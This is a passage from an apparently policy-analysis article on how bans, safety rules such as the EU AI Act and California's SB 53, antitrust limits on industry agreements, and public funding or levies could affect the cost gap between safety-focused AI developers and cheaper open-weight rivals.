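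If a ban led customers to pay frontier developers $1 billion more a year, and the developers divided it as Anthropic now divides its revenue, computing for other research would get more than ten times as much as safety work. Even if the developers tripled safety's share, safety work would get $105 million.

The ban might not raise profits much, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other on price and customers could switch to American open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Meta published one in October and the start-up Reflection AI released another, Beam, the same month. Frontier developers would gain more from a ban on all open-weight models, but that would also cut off the outside research and cost customers much more.

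Higher profits would also give developers more to lose and a stronger incentive to race, which could make them either more or less cautious.

### What Washington has done since

Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that a listing and sanctions were "on the table" (Axios' *AI+ Government*). A listing probably would not keep a company's models out of the United States. Zhipu is already on the list, and Harvey, an American legal software company, still trained one of Zhipu's open models for its own use.

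Two proposals in Congress would restrict what the government buys:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models made by "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover other companies' software built on those models.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and others, including "derivative" models made by retraining or distilling them.

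Neither was law by mid-October. Both could apply to copies that people have already downloaded, because agencies would have to remove them. But finding those copies would be hard, since anyone can rename and adapt an open-weight model. The House committees compare the problem with removing Huawei's network equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme.

A rule the Commerce Department imposed in November restricts sales of AI chips to data centres abroad, but not the use of models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

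Congress also wants cheaper American models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' recommendations begin with "Build the American Alternative". If this policy succeeds, it will push down Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices as much as Chinese models do. Its supporters want to protect national security and America's lead, not frontier developers' profits.

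The committees worry that Chinese developers will raise prices once American companies depend on them, and point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate. But customers have some protection against later price increases, because they can keep running a copy they already have for as long as it is good enough. This protection exists for the same reason that open weights are dangerous, which is that they can't be recalled once released.

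### Four ways to treat the cost gap

Governments and companies could respond in several ways to the gap in costs between careful and careless developers.

| Measure | What exists now | Does it reach a downloaded copy? | Who pays? | Effect on the cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Proposals covering government and defence only | Yes, if the user knows what it is running | Customers | Removes some cheap rivals but not American ones |
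| Safety duties for all developers | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | No | Developers, then customers | Narrows it slightly, if enforced |
| Standards agreed among developers | Voluntary commitments | No | Developers that join | Widens it for those that join |
| Public or pooled funding | Government testing institutes and a small industry fund | It can pay to test the model and repair what it attacks | Taxpayers, companies and donors | Takes some costs off developers' books |

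### Rules for every seller

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models that are just as capable. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

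The strictest European rules therefore cover powerful open-weight models, including Chinese ones offered in Europe. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers and ask them to withdraw a model from the market. But withdrawing a model only stops new copies from its official source, and a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European business.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Zhipu's revenue was 724 million yuan in 2025, about $100 million, so the heavier duties apply to its American rivals but not to Zhipu. Along with small companies, the threshold exempts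 some of the low-cost entrants that frontier developers complain about.

SB 53 does not require independent testing before release. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, Axios reports. Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits it would work only if China took part.

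Mandatory testing costs small developers a larger share of their revenue. If the law required two $5 million tests a year, they would cost about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and more than 4% of MiniMax's annualised revenue from the first half of 2026. Sacks and other critics call rules that entrench the largest companies "regulatory capture". A law could reduce this problem by requiring tests only for the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, or by having the government pay for them.

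Common safety rules would not bring prices close together. By the earlier estimate, a much larger safety programme at Zhipu would close only about 4% of the price gap between GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Frontier developers would face less competition from rivals that skimp on safety, but they would still have to compete with much cheaper models.

### Agreements among rivals

Developers could agree on common safety standards without waiting for a law, as OpenAI has proposed, but competition law limits what they can agree on. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn price-fixing between competitors, but for agreements on technical standards they usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

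In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument much like the one that cheap AI threatens safety. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI would face the same objection if they agreed to keep token prices high to pay for safety.

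Companies can also use a safety standard to exclude a cheaper product. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires didn't want a widely used fire safety code to allow plastic tubing. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled that the antitrust laws applied to this campaign. An AI standards body could face a similar lawsuit if closed developers controlled it and wrote a test that no open-weight model could pass.

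Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Sherman Act has generally not covered companies that lobby together for a law, even when they want it in order to hurt a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both ask Washington for rules that burden open models, but a private pact to shut those models out would be legally risky.

The legality of an agreement to delay new models is unclear. Agreeing to run the same tests looks like setting a standard, but promising not to release anything before a certain date looks like limiting output. A government order would remove most of this legal risk. It would also bind developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement, at least if they operate in that country.

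Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a middle course that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. An industry-funded body under federal oversight would test models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but the body's reviews could later become binding. Federal oversight would make it harder for the largest companies to write the tests in their own favor.

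### Money that does not depend on profit

Governments already pay for some safety work. Britain launched what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and the United States funds CAISI. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 a week after its release, and the testing did not depend on Moonshot's profits or goodwill. SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could give outside researchers some of the computing power they lack. The signatories of the July letter also ask policymakers to expand researchers' access to computing and invest in shared evaluation tools.

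In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced a shared AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. That is about 0.4% of what Anthropic alone seems to spend on safety in a year.

A levy could raise far more. A 1% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would raise about $270 million, or $1.1 billion a year. To fund the same amount of safety work by protecting profits, a ban on cheap rivals would have to raise the two companies' revenue by about $31 billion a year, if 3.5% of the increase went to safety. The levy would cost them 1% of sales, which is very small compared with a price gap of six to one. Hosts of open-weight models would have to pay it too, or part of the market would escape it. Nobody could collect it from a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

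Public money can pay for safety research, testing and shared tools, but a developer still has to filter its own customers' requests and give up sales when it delays a model. A government institute also cannot make a foreign developer fix the problems that the institute's tests find.

Public money can still reduce the harm from model copies already in circulation. Governments could pay programmers to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its $4 million in grants under Project Glasswing. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use a Chinese model, an American one or none at all.
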